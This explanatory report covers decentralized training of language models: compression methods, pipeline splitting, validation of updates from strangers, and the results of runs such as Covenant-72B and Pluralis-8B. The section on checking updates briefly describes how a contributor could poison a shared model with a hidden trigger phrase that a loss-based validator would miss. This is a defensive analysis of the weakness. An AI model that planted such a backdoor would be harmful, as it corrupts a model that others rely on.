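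That gap has since narrowed somewhat. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (*How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, 2026) trained models with up to 96 nodes and 30 inner steps. They compared several optimizers, the rules that turn a gradient into a change in the parameters. These are the losses for their larger model, which had 512 million parameters.

| Optimizer | Ordinary training | 8 nodes | 32 nodes | 96 nodes | Rise at 96 nodes |
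|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.691 | 2.785 | 2.958 | 12% |
| Muon | 2.586 | 2.615 | 2.677 | 2.787 | 8% |
| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.579 | 2.618 | 2.676 | 4% |
| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.610 | 2.625 | 2.663 | 2% |

The same team's 178-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.880 using ordinary training, AdamW (the optimizer DiLoCo originally used) and about an eighth of the larger model's compute. Spreading the larger model over 96 nodes therefore wasted more than seven eighths of the computing.

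Most of this damage comes from how AdamW rescales gradients, not from drift. AdamW divides each number in the gradient by a running estimate of that number's typical size. A node that sees one ninety-sixth of the batch has a noisy gradient and a noisy estimate, and averaging 96 separately rescaled updates isn't the same as rescaling the average gradient. Belilovsky and colleagues tested this on the smaller model by synchronizing 64 nodes after every step, which leaves no time for drift. AdamW's loss still rose by 9.6%, against 11.4% with 30 inner steps. SPlus is less sensitive because, after a change of coordinates, it uses only the sign of each number.

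The 2% for SPlus makes it look slightly better than it is, because SPlus isn't the best optimizer for ordinary training. Training on 96 nodes with SPlus gave a loss 4% higher than training with SOAP in a single data centre. Judging by how much SOAP's loss fell between the smaller and the larger model, that gap is equivalent to about a 2.4-fold difference in compute.

### Making each update smaller

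Nodes can also send less data. Quantization rounds each number so that it takes fewer bits. INTELLECT-1 sent 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, and Streaming DiLoCo used 4-bit ones. Sparsification leaves out most of the numbers. In top-k sparsification, a node sends only the k numbers with the largest magnitude, since these change the model most.

Used carelessly, top-k would permanently discard any parameter that always needed a small push in the same direction. Error feedback prevents this. The node keeps a record, e, of everything it hasn't sent, and adds it to the next update, so that small changes build up until they are large enough to go out. SparseLoCo combines all of these with DiLoCo's inner steps. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, give its equations for each node:

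sent = Q(Top-k(β e + Δ))

new e = β e + Δ − sent

Here Δ is the change after the inner steps, as in DiLoCo, and Q rounds the result. The factor β, set at 0.95, makes old leftovers fade slowly. Every node then averages what the others sent and subtracts the average from the shared parameters:

new θ = θ − α × average of sent

The step size α was 1 for most of the training.

Lidin and colleagues used this method for a model with 72 billion parameters. At 32 bits each, a full update is 288 GB. SparseLoCo divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest changes from each. A change takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position in the block (2^12 is 4,096). The compression is therefore

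(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

which brings the update down to about 2 GB. The nodes send it once every 30 steps, so on average they upload about 66 MB per step instead of 288 GB.

According to its developers, SparseLoCo produces better models than DiLoCo, even though it holds back 98% of the numbers in each exchange. If that result holds in larger networks, such heavy compression harms the model less than one would expect.

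The download is harder to shrink than the upload. Different nodes pick different parameters to send, so each node has to fetch every other contributor's update and do the averaging itself. With 20 nodes, that is about 37 GB per exchange, and the amount grows with the number of nodes. Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 70 seconds on average, after 20 minutes of computing, on connections limited to 110 Mbit/s up and 500 Mbit/s down. But at those speeds the upload alone would take more than two minutes and the download about ten. The figures would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast and more than most homes have.

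### Splitting the model itself

With DiLoCo or SparseLoCo, each node has to hold the entire model, so home computers can't train large models this way. Pipeline parallelism instead splits the model's layers into consecutive stages, each on a different node. The first node processes a passage of text and sends the next node its activations, the intermediate numbers that the next layers need. The last node calculates the prediction error, and the gradients travel back along the same route.

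*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind from the start-up Pluralis Research, which used it to train a model of 8.6 billion parameters split into seven stages. For a passage of 4,096 tokens, each stage passes 5,120 numbers per token to the next, so one handover at 32 bits per number is 671 megabits. Sending that over a 200 Mbit/s connection would take more than three seconds, and the nodes would spend most of their time waiting.

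Pluralis cut the traffic between nodes about a hundredfold by changing the model. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total for each token, here a list of 5,120 numbers. Pluralis requires each layer's output to be a mixture of about 51 fixed patterns, so a node needs to send only the amount of each pattern, and the next node can rebuild all 5,120 numbers exactly. This restriction limits what each layer can add, but the team found no harm to training in tests with 1-billion-parameter models.

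This kind of traffic slows larger models relatively less. The activations grow in proportion to the model's width d, the length of that running list, while the arithmetic in each layer grows with d². Doubling the width doubles the traffic but quadruples the work, so each FLOP needs half the bandwidth. Delays also matter less, since an 80-millisecond round trip is a smaller share of the total time when each stage computes for longer. A larger model loses part of this advantage if it needs more stages, because in Agora the activations return to a coordinating program after each stage, which adds a round trip.

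A busy network has several copies of each stage, and these drift apart like DiLoCo's copies. Agora's nodes average 5% of a stage's parameters in the background every 20 steps, so they cover all of them in 400 steps. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the number of copies remains a constraint at any model size. Even so, 700 nodes in seven stages would make 100 copies of the model instead of 700, which is an advantage given the penalty for adding nodes.

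Other ways of splitting a model suit the internet less well. Tensor parallelism, which divides individual matrix multiplications between chips, requires the chips to exchange data after every one or two multiplications, so developers use it only over the fastest links. A mixture-of-experts model could have its expert networks on different nodes, but *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) notes that researchers had not demonstrated an early scheme of this kind beyond 257 million parameters.

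### Generating attempts for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is much easier to spread over the internet than pretraining because many nodes can generate attempts at problems while a small group of well-connected machines updates the model. Leela Chess Zero divided its work this way. An attempt is also about as easy to send as a game of chess, since ten thousand tokens take up roughly 40 kilobytes.

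In asynchronous reinforcement learning, nodes keep making attempts with the model version they have instead of sitting idle while they download the newest one. Epoch AI says this version is often two to five updates old. Because the attempts come from an older model, the training machines have to run the current model on them before calculating an update. This takes extra computing, but the network doesn't have to stop for each exchange.

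Nodes still need the new parameters fairly often, and a language model has far more of them to send than Leela. AlphaZero's network was about 110 megabytes. *AuroraRL* (2026) measured 566 seconds to send all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model at 250 Mbit/s. As the testers spread the nodes over more data centres, a system that sent all the parameters lost 83% of its throughput. AuroraRL sends only the changes, which took a quarter of a second at 10 Gbit/s, against 17 seconds for the full set.

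Reinforcement learning also suits decentralized networks because writing attempts takes more GPU time than learning from them. A chip writing one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for its own memory, and a fast link to other chips doesn't shorten that wait. In its INTELLECT-2 run, Prime Intellect shifted the work further towards writing by discarding groups of attempts that had all scored alike, since the model can't learn from them. The nodes writing attempts then had four times as much computing to do as the nodes training the model. But reinforcement learning needs a good pretrained model to start from, so a network that can do only reinforcement learning depends on someone else for pretraining.

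### Checking updates from strangers

SETI@home could check a doubtful result by sending the same small job to another computer. That doesn't work well for pretraining. In Lidin and colleagues' run, one contribution was 20 minutes of work on at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, so repeating every contribution would double the computing the run needed. Mistakes also do more harm in pretraining, because a bad update is averaged into everybody's copy of the model, whereas a false SETI@home result spoiled only one work unit.

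Gauntlet, the system that Lidin and colleagues used, tests what an update does instead of how the node produced it. A program called a validator takes a small batch of text and calculates

score = loss before the update − loss after the update

A useful update lowers the loss, so it gets a positive score. To save time, the validator tests only some of the nodes in each round. It keeps a long-term rating for each node, like a chess rating, so that whether the node's work counts doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky batch.

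The network rewards nodes for useful updates, which gives people a reason to cheat, most simply by copying somebody else's update. Gauntlet therefore assigns each node its own text, and the validator gives an update a negative score if it helps more on other text than on the assigned text. The system also scales each update to the median size so that no single node can dominate the average with a huge one. On average, 24.4 nodes submitted updates in each round and the validator accepted 16.9.

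Testing an update on a batch of text is a good way to tell whether it is useful, but a weak way to tell whether it is safe. A contributor could send an update that improves predictions on ordinary text and also trains the model to respond in a particular way to a rare phrase. The validator would detect this only if the phrase was in its batch. Contributors also have to trust whoever runs the validator.

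Pluralis relies mainly on controlling which nodes can join. A central program checks that a new node has enough memory, a fast enough connection and unmodified software. It then issues a short-lived digital certificate, which other nodes check before accepting a connection. Outsiders can hold only the middle stages of the model, and only Pluralis's own nodes calculate the averages. Anyone with suitable hardware can join, so the network is permissionless, but it can't run without the company.

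### Departures and slow machines

Machines fail in data centres too. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs, where 419 unexpected interruptions occurred in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta owned spare machines and could restart from a saved copy. In an open network, a machine may go missing because its owner has turned it off for the night.

The remedies mostly avoid waiting for slow or missing nodes. SparseLoCo's network keeps slightly more nodes active than it needs, so that a spare can replace one that drops out. Agora's coordinating programs skip workers that have stopped responding and send more text to the faster ones. In tests with 1-billion-parameter models, training still worked with nodes that differed tenfold, but quality fell when fewer than about 85% of the nodes took part in the averaging.

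Nodes that join during training create a different problem, because the parameters they download are out of date by the time the download finishes. In Agora, a new node spends 400 steps only receiving averages, then trains on real text for 100 steps before its own parameters are included in the average. Including them immediately would set back the other nodes' training.

With DiLoCo, skipping a failed exchange is risky because the exchange brings the copies back together. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) proposes replacing the exact synchronization with a partial one that keeps the differences between copies small. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) instead uses a central program that merges updates as soon as enough groups of chips have reported. The program gives more weight to groups that have processed more text and includes late updates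 in a later merge. The team simulated 2.4 million chips that each fail once a year, or one failure every 13 seconds. The chips did useful work 40% of the time as one group and 86% of the time when divided into 16 groups. However, Google controls all its chips, and the design assumes that nobody submits false updates.

Some obstacles are more mundane. To pool GPUs at several universities, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, had to deal with firewalls that block incoming connections, incompatible driver versions, and chips whose different number formats can cause unnoticed errors. Their solution is for every site to connect outwards to one cloud server. They have tested it on models of up to about a billion parameters.

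### Do the remedies add up?

Optimists can point out that no remedy has yet hit a hard limit. In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), Alexander Long of Pluralis wrote that decentralized training had "no core technical blocker". His company's business depends on this, but Epoch AI, which has no such stake, reached a similar conclusion in December 2025. Its estimate started from INTELLECT-1, which used only DiLoCo and 8-bit rounding. Rounding to 4 bits and sending a quarter of the numbers would make each update eight times smaller, so the same connections could support a model eight times as large. Since training compute should grow with the square of a model's size, the run could use 64 times as much compute. Sending updates while the nodes keep computing would allow another fourfold increase. Together, these changes would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, close to GPT-4's total but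 only about a sixty-fifth of GPT-6 Astra's.

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that training a frontier model on ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. At the time, the largest model trained with DiLoCo had 10 billion parameters, and newer compression methods have since weakened his point about speed. He still seems right about pretraining on home computers, because SparseLoCo's nodes needed eight data-centre chips each and Pluralis required at least 200 Mbit/s.

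The better sceptical argument is that the losses multiply. Agora processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing as a data centre with Nvidia H100 chips would have. In Belilovsky and colleagues' tests, the best ordinary training could match the best result with 96 nodes using 2.4 times less compute. The two figures come from different systems, but a run with both losses would need nearly four times as much compute as a data centre to produce the same model. Epoch AI concedes that developers haven't tried many of these techniques at scale or in combination. Luo and colleagues went further in October 2026 and called the problems of unequal hardware, unreliable connections and incompatible networks unsolved at the scale that open participation needs.

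The number of nodes is a bigger uncertainty than bandwidth. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra. At eight GPUs per node, that would be at least 12,500 nodes, while the best tests used at most 96 nodes and a model of half a billion parameters. A network could stay within the tested range by admitting about a hundred nodes of 1,000 GPUs each, but each of those nodes would be a data centre.

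## What have decentralized training runs produced so far?

Developers have used most of these methods in real runs, though on models far smaller than the companies' best. In a small early trial in 2021, about 40 volunteers trained sahajBERT, a Bengali language model, over the internet. BigScience's *Petals*, which opened the next year, runs an already trained 70-billion-parameter model at up to six tokens a second and lets users adapt models to their own tasks, but nobody pretrains models on it.

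Five larger runs followed, starting in late 2024. In the table, training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects, with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Run | Date | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Training compute (FLOP) | Who could join | Hardware per node | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 10 | 1,000 | 6 × 10^22 | Approved contributors | Eight H100 chips | 32.7 |
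| INTELLECT-2 | May 2025 | 32 | Reinforcement learning only | Not comparable | Anyone with suitable hardware | Enough GPUs to run the model | Not reported |
| Consilience | 2025, unfinished | 40 | 1,200 of a planned 20,000 | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved contributors | About one eight-GPU server | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 | 1,100 | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with suitable hardware | At least eight B200 chips | 67.1 |
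| Pluralis-8B | June 2026 | 8.6 | 500 | 2.6 × 10^22 | Anyone with suitable hardware | One GPU with at least 24 GB of memory | Not reported |

The three MMLU scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who tested every model with the same software. Covenant-72B still seems to be the largest decentralized pretraining run to have finished. Training it took slightly more compute than BLOOM, about a fifth as much as the model that Marin trained on 768 donated chips, and about a two-thousandth as much as GPT-6 Astra.

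### INTELLECT-1 and Consilience

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on three continents, with up to 14 nodes and 112 H100 chips at once. Contributors couldn't use their own machines. According to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*, they had to use the company's platform to rent H100s it had selected, at about $20 an hour. In practice they contributed money, which paid for time on data-centre chips.

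The INTELLECT-1 run showed that nodes on different continents could train one model together. They alternated about 38 minutes of computing with 8.3 minutes of exchanging updates, so they spent 82% of the time computing. The resulting model was weak. The Decoder, in *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents*, doubted that it would match even smaller open models, and tests by Lidin and colleagues support that doubt. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B has fewer parameters and came out 16 months earlier, yet it beat INTELLECT-1 on all seven of their tests and scored 41.7 on MMLU. Meta used twice as much text and about 40% more compute, which probably explains some of the gap.

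Nous Research, an American start-up, planned a much bigger training run. Its *Democratizing AI* introduced Psyche, a network for decentralized training, and a first model, Consilience, to be trained on 20 trillion tokens. The training would have taken 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice as much as Marin's largest run. The version that Lidin and colleagues tested had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, or 6% of the planned total.

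Consilience scored lower than INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests, although it used nearly five times as much compute. Its MMLU score of 24.2 is what random guessing would produce. It was trained on enough text for its size, with 30 tokens per parameter compared with the roughly 20 that the Chinchilla study recommends. The choice of text may explain part of the result, because Nous mixed web pages in many languages with a lot of computer code and deliberately avoided text picked to raise test scores. The training schedule may explain more. Developers usually make large changes to the parameters early in a run and smaller ones towards the end, and a model tends to improve noticeably as the changes shrink. If Nous set its schedule for 20 trillion tokens, the tests took place long before that point. The scores are therefore poor evidence for or against Psyche's method.

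Nous began with approved nodes and planned to open the network later. It hadn't yet found a practical way to check strangers' work. Its idea was to compare two nodes' updates from the same text, much as BOINC compares two results, but even identical chips can produce slightly different answers. The checker has to allow some difference to avoid rejecting honest nodes, but allowing too much lets an attacker push the model a little at every step.

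### Did Covenant-72B match LLaMA-2-70B?

Covenant AI, the start-up behind Covenant-72B, reported an MMLU score of 67.1, against 65.6 for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres and released in July 2023. This is the best result from decentralized pretraining so far. The results on the other six tests, which cover school science (ARC and OpenBookQA) and everyday reasoning (PIQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande), make it look less impressive. The table also includes K2, which the open research group LLM360 trained in an ordinary cluster.

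| Test (% correct) | Covenant-72B | K2 (65 billion parameters) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| Average | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |

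LLaMA-2-70B is ahead on five of the seven tests, and Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU came entirely from the last 1.3% of its training text. Covenant-72B trained on ordinary web pages for most of the run, then on about 14 billion tokens of better material in a phase called annealing. More than a quarter of that material was examples of instructions and answers. Annealing raised its MMLU score from 62.5, three points behind LLaMA-2-70B, to 67.1, while its scores on four of the other tests fell slightly.

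The comparison does not control for training data. Meta had the advantage of training LLaMA-2-70B on nearly twice as much text, but Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B on a web dataset from 2024, by which time researchers had become much better at filtering out junk.

K2 is a fairer comparison because it is closer to Covenant-72B in date and compute. Covenant-72B scored higher than K2 on three of the seven tests and lower on four, and their averages are almost the same. A proper test would train the same model on the same text in one data centre, but nobody has done that with 72 billion parameters. Lidin and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to text and training recipes. I think that is probably right, and at this scale any quality lost by training over the internet looks too small to distinguish from the other differences.

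Covenant AI then made a chat version by tuning the model on another 14.8 billion tokens, offline instead of on the network. The chat model solved 26% of the competition problems in the MATH test, compared with 11% for Meta's chat version of LLaMA-2-70B and 19% for K2's. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it scored 55%, below Meta's model at 63% and K2's at 70%. OpenAI's o1 had already passed 90% on MATH in 2024.

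Covenant-72B reached roughly the level of LLaMA-2-70B 32 months after Meta did. Jack Clark described Covenant-72B in issue 449 of his AI research newsletter, *ImportAI*, as a standard model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the centralized rivals, but he takes decentralized training seriously. He can imagine that many models trained this way will one day run on phones and laptops, while the most capable models stay in the companies' data centres.

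### How open was the Covenant run?

The two participant counts reported for Covenant-72B, 20 and 70, measure different things. In each round, the network averaged together updates from at most 20 nodes. Over the whole run, at least 70 network identities had an update accepted. Lidin and colleagues call 70 a lower bound because an identity can change hands. But one owner can also hold several identities, so there may have been fewer than 70 separate people or companies.

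The run had slightly fewer nodes than the team had hoped for, so it needed more time to get through its training text. The team had planned to lower the learning rate steadily throughout the run, but instead held it flat for 13,500 steps partway through. The learning rate sets how much each step changes the parameters.

Each round took about 21 minutes, so the 6,190 rounds add up to about 91 days if nothing interrupted them. An average of 24.4 nodes with eight chips each were submitting updates, which gives

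24.4 × 8 × 91 × 24 ≈ 426,000 chip-hours

Renting the chips for that work would cost about $1.7 million at $4 an hour per chip. Lidin and colleagues report that nodes spent 94.5% of their time computing, but that figure doesn't account for the updates the network rejected, nearly a third of the total. If those updates were honest work, only about 65% of the contributed computing time went into the model.

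Covenant AI called the run permissionless, and it was, in the sense that nobody vetted individuals. The hardware requirement kept almost everybody out anyway. Every node had to hold the whole model, and also three other numbers for each parameter: two running averages that the AdamW optimizer needs and the record of changes the node hadn't sent yet. At four bytes per number, that comes to

4 × 72.7 × 10^9 × 4 bytes ≈ 1.2 terabytes

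The most expensive gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight B200s costs several hundred thousand dollars, so the contributors already ran or rented data-centre machines.

Covenant AI's contributors were also paid. The run took place on Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network divided into projects called subnets, which receive newly issued tokens and distribute them to the people who do their work. Unlike SETI@home's volunteers, who got a score and a place on a leaderboard, these contributors were closer to suppliers and would presumably leave if another buyer offered more.

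### The break with Bittensor

Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, about a month after describing the model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026) reports accusations by Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare. A group of three people must approve Bittensor's software upgrades, and Dare said that Jacob Steeves, one of the network's founders, effectively controlled that group. He also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant AI by suspending its token payments, removing its control over its own chat channels, shutting down its infrastructure and selling tokens whenever the two sides were in conflict. Dare and Steeves had earlier co-authored the 2025 paper on Gauntlet, the system that scored updates in the run.

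Steeves answered the next day that he had no power to suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's three subnets because the subnets weren't running, and that the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts, which he described as honest criticism. He didn't respond to the claim that he controlled the upgrades.

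An outsider can't settle most of this, but Steeves accepts that he sold and that his sales changed how many tokens Covenant AI's subnets received. He argues that any holder can do the same, which may be true under the rules, but a founder with large holdings can cut a project's income much more than an ordinary holder can. So even if a network lets anyone contribute computing, one person can still have a lot of influence over whether a run gets paid for.

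The dispute didn't harm the model, because Covenant AI had already released it under a licence that lets anyone copy it. A dispute halfway through a three-month run would have been more serious. Bittensor's main token lost 15% of its value within two hours of the announcement, and a drop like that cuts the pay of everyone working for tokens. Dare said his team would continue decentralized training elsewhere.

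### Pluralis-8B and the consumer GPUs

Pluralis Research tested whether people with a single graphics card could take part. The run lasted 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Avraham and colleagues measured 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, slightly more than the rule of thumb gives. By that rule, the run used about an eighteenth of Covenant-72B's training compute.

Over the 40 days, 176 operators contributed 330 machines. Machines joined the network 669 times and left 607 times, counting those that left and came back. Around step 40,000, a large group of machines disappeared at once. The model's error rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening.

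Computers at 612 internet addresses asked to join the Pluralis run, and 208 got in, typically after waiting almost six hours. Pluralis admitted at most 60 contributors at a time, partly because extra copies of each part of the model tend to drift apart. As in BOINC, contributors could see their score and ranking. BOINC has been losing volunteers for years, whereas this run turned away two thirds of applicants before it had a model to show. But interest over forty days, while the project was new, isn't a good guide to how many would stay for a year.

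Of the 330 machines, 55% used one of two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 or RTX 5090. The others used professional workstation cards or the L40S, a data-centre card. By late June, only about 40% of the machines online used gaming cards, so the description "mostly consumer GPUs" doesn't fit the whole run.

The rest of the hardware was even less like a home PC. Contributors needed at least 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, and the median machine had 504, while a gaming PC usually has between 16 and 64. The median download speed was 703 Mbit/s. Many of these cards were probably in rented servers, so Pluralis has shown that consumer chips can train a model together over the internet, but it has not yet shown that consumers can do this with their own computers.

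Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power itself. Only its own machines ran for the first 5,000 of the 60,000 steps, and after that it ran 44 machines alongside about 60 contributed ones. Its machines at the two ends of the model had 30% of the network's peak computing power. It also ran a quarter of the machines in the middle, and if those were about as fast as the contributors' machines, Pluralis provided nearly half of the network's peak computing power.

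The whole network processed about 170,000 tokens a second and had a combined peak speed of 39,700 teraFLOP/s. An H100 peaks at 989 teraFLOP/s, so at the network's 63% efficiency relative to H100s in a data centre, the number of H100s that could have done the same job is

39,700 × 0.63 ÷ 989 ≈ 25

Renting 25 chips for 40 days at $4 an hour each would cost about $100,000, a small bill for a company. Running the network must have taken Pluralis's engineers far more effort than renting a few servers. The run makes sense as a test of the method, but it was a poor way to get an 8-billion-parameter model.

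Contributors' cards did useful work less than half the time, while Pluralis's own cards at the two ends were busy more than 80% of the time. Pluralis had put more machines in the middle than it needed so that the others wouldn't slow down when some left. Distance also mattered, as the machines with the shortest delays processed 98 batches a minute and those with the longest processed 58. Some of that difference may come from the hardware, because the nearby machines were also more often L40S cards. Connections faster than the required 200 Mbit/s made no difference.

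### What the Pluralis run says about quality

Avraham and colleagues judge the model by its training loss, which ended at 2.41, and give no benchmark scores. Pluralis also trained the same design on a dedicated cluster for 27,000 steps, a little under half the length of the decentralized run, and its loss stayed slightly lower.

The gap between the decentralized version and the cluster version was small. It measures the harm from unreliable machines and failed exchanges, because both versions used the same compressed messages between parts of the model and the same partial averaging. For the same reason, the comparison can't measure any harm from the compression, which the company had checked separately on much smaller models.

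This evidence doesn't show how Pluralis-8B compares with a conventionally trained model of its size. It was trained on a quarter as much text as LLaMA-2-7B, which was released three years earlier, so it would be surprising if it were much better.

### A model that no contributor can copy

Each Covenant-72B node held a full copy of the model, whereas a contributor to Pluralis-8B held one stage, which was four of the model's 32 layers. The programs that passed text between the stages held no layers.

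Splitting a model into stages lets each stage fit on one graphics card. Pluralis also has a commercial reason for doing it. If nobody can copy the finished model, people have to use it through the network, which can presumably charge them and share the income with those who trained it. The company calls this arrangement Protocol Learning. Linux works in almost the opposite way, since anyone may copy the whole kernel and contributors earn their living some other way. A network that pays contributors from a model's income might attract more computing power than one that relies on donations, but the public could use the model only on the network's terms.

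Pluralis could have put the whole model together at any time during this run, because it had machines in all seven stages and saved copies of the parameters to cloud storage every 500 steps. The company describes the system as one in which no single party ever has the full model, but Avraham and colleagues say the run was not decentralized in this sense and depended on Pluralis's machines. They present a network without a central operator as a goal.

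### CrowdGPT

CrowdGPT, a late-2026 project, asks people to train a model on their home PCs. It can't yet be ranked against the other runs because its first model has no scores. *Crowd-v1*, the project's page for that model, describes a file of random numbers that clients can download and start training together. The project warns that the model has learned nothing about language and shouldn't be expected to write coherent text.

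The page even gives two sizes for the model, 657 million and 502 million parameters. The listed design works out to 657 million. The smaller number fits the same design with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens instead of 152,000, so it is probably left over from an earlier version.

Either way the model is tiny. By the Chinchilla rule, a model with 657 million parameters should read about 13 billion tokens, which takes

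120 × (6.57 × 10^8)² ≈ 5 × 10^19 FLOP

A good gaming card that sustained 10^14 FLOP/s could do CrowdGPT's training run alone in about six days. If the volunteers succeed, they will show that the software works on home machines, which would be new for a language model of this size, but they won't have needed to pool their computing power.

### Prime Intellect returns to a single cluster

For its second model, INTELLECT-2, released in May 2025, Prime Intellect skipped pretraining and used reinforcement learning to improve QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone could join and use suitable hardware to generate attempts at mathematics and programming problems. Accepting work from strangers was safer than in pretraining, because the network could check each attempt before using it for training.

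INTELLECT-2 improved very little on QwQ-32B, the model it was trained from. Prime Intellect measured 78.8% for INTELLECT-2 and 76.6% for QwQ-32B on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, so the gap is less than one problem. The two models scored about the same on the 2025 problems, and INTELLECT-2 was slightly worse at following detailed instructions. Alibaba had already put QwQ-32B through a lot of reinforcement learning, which left little for the volunteers to add. The run is good evidence that a scattered network can do this kind of training, but it shows very little about how much such a network could improve a model.

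Prime Intellect returned to centralized training for INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025. It started with a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had already pretrained, which has 106 billion parameters and uses about 12 billion of them for each token. Prime Intellect then did the reinforcement learning on 512 Nvidia H200 chips in one cluster, more than four times as many chips as INTELLECT-1 used at its peak.

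Prime Intellect knew more than almost anyone about training over the internet, but it rented a cluster of 512 connected chips to train its best model. The simplest explanation is convenience, since a company with such a cluster doesn't have to check strangers' work, wait for slow downloads or replace machines that drop out. The choice doesn't prove that the decentralized method had failed, because the company had just shown that it worked for the same kind of training.

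## How much computing could a decentralized network gather?

Prime Intellect's cluster for INTELLECT-3 had less than a hundredth as many chips as OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. Even with perfect training software, a decentralized network would need people to connect enough machines. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many it might get by looking at three existing pools of computing: Folding@home at its peak, the Bitcoin network, and the world's idle AI chips. From the first two it concluded that the largest decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. The low end corresponds roughly to volunteers and the high end to paid participants.

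Epoch AI probably set the starting point too high. It put the effective speed of the biggest network, Covenant AI's, at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That looks like the chips' peak speed, because training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP over about 91 days, an average of 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

### Volunteers

For the first pool, Epoch AI multiplied Folding@home's best announced speed by 100 days:

2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s × 100 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

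In 100 days at its announced peak speed, Folding@home would do about as much computing as OpenAI used for GPT-4, and a fiftieth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. That figure is too high because the announced speed was inflated. The more careful count of about 0.5 × 10^18 native FLOP/s gives 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than twice what Marin's ten-person team used on donated chips. The peak also lasted only weeks. At its October 2025 speed, Folding@home would do about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP in 100 days, slightly less than Marin used for its small Snowball model.

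Over its lifetime, SETI@home performed four to ten times as much computation as it took to train INTELLECT-1, depending on which of the project's figures one trusts, but its volunteers needed more than 14 years to do so.

A top gaming card can now sustain about 10^14 FLOP/s in AI training, some 60 times the speed that Zimmerman and colleagues assumed for a Folding@home GPU. Folding@home had 280,000 GPUs at its 2020 peak. That many top cards running nonstop for 100 days would do 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, a quarter of Astra's total. But few volunteers own cards that good, and many gaming cards have less than the 24 gigabytes of memory that Pluralis required.

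### What Bitcoin pays for

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose users keep a shared record of payments on computers around the world. About every ten minutes, a participant called a miner adds a block of new payments to the record and receives newly created coins. To win that right, the miner has to find a number that, when combined with the block and put through a scrambling function called a hash, gives a result below a set target. Nobody knows a better method than guessing. The software adjusts the target about every two weeks to keep blocks coming at that pace.

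The difficulty of the puzzle was 126.23 trillion in late July 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026). Finding one block then takes, on average,

126.23 × 10^12 × 2^32 ≈ 5.4 × 10^23 guesses

Bitcoin miners guess numbers until one wins, and checking the winning number takes one calculation. This system, called proof of work, lets the network pay strangers without trusting them or repeating their work. Nobody has found a way to check AI training with nearly as little computing. *GPT@home*, an essay by Gensyn, a start-up that builds infrastructure for training on other people's computers, points out that paid contributors have a reason to claim work they never did. Bitcoin avoids this problem because its guesses only have to show that the miner made them, whereas an AI network needs the result to be good.

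Payment lets a network grow far beyond what volunteers will donate. Bitcoin miners earned about $17.2 billion in 2025, according to The Block's *2026 Bitcoin Mining Outlook* (2025). Electricity for Folding@home's GPUs at the 2020 peak cost about $150,000 a day, which would come to $55 million over a full year, so Bitcoin paid out more than 300 times as much. Only about 1% of miners' income came from the fees that users pay for transactions. The rest was new coins, which have value because other people want to buy them, so people who wanted to own Bitcoin paid for almost all of this computing.

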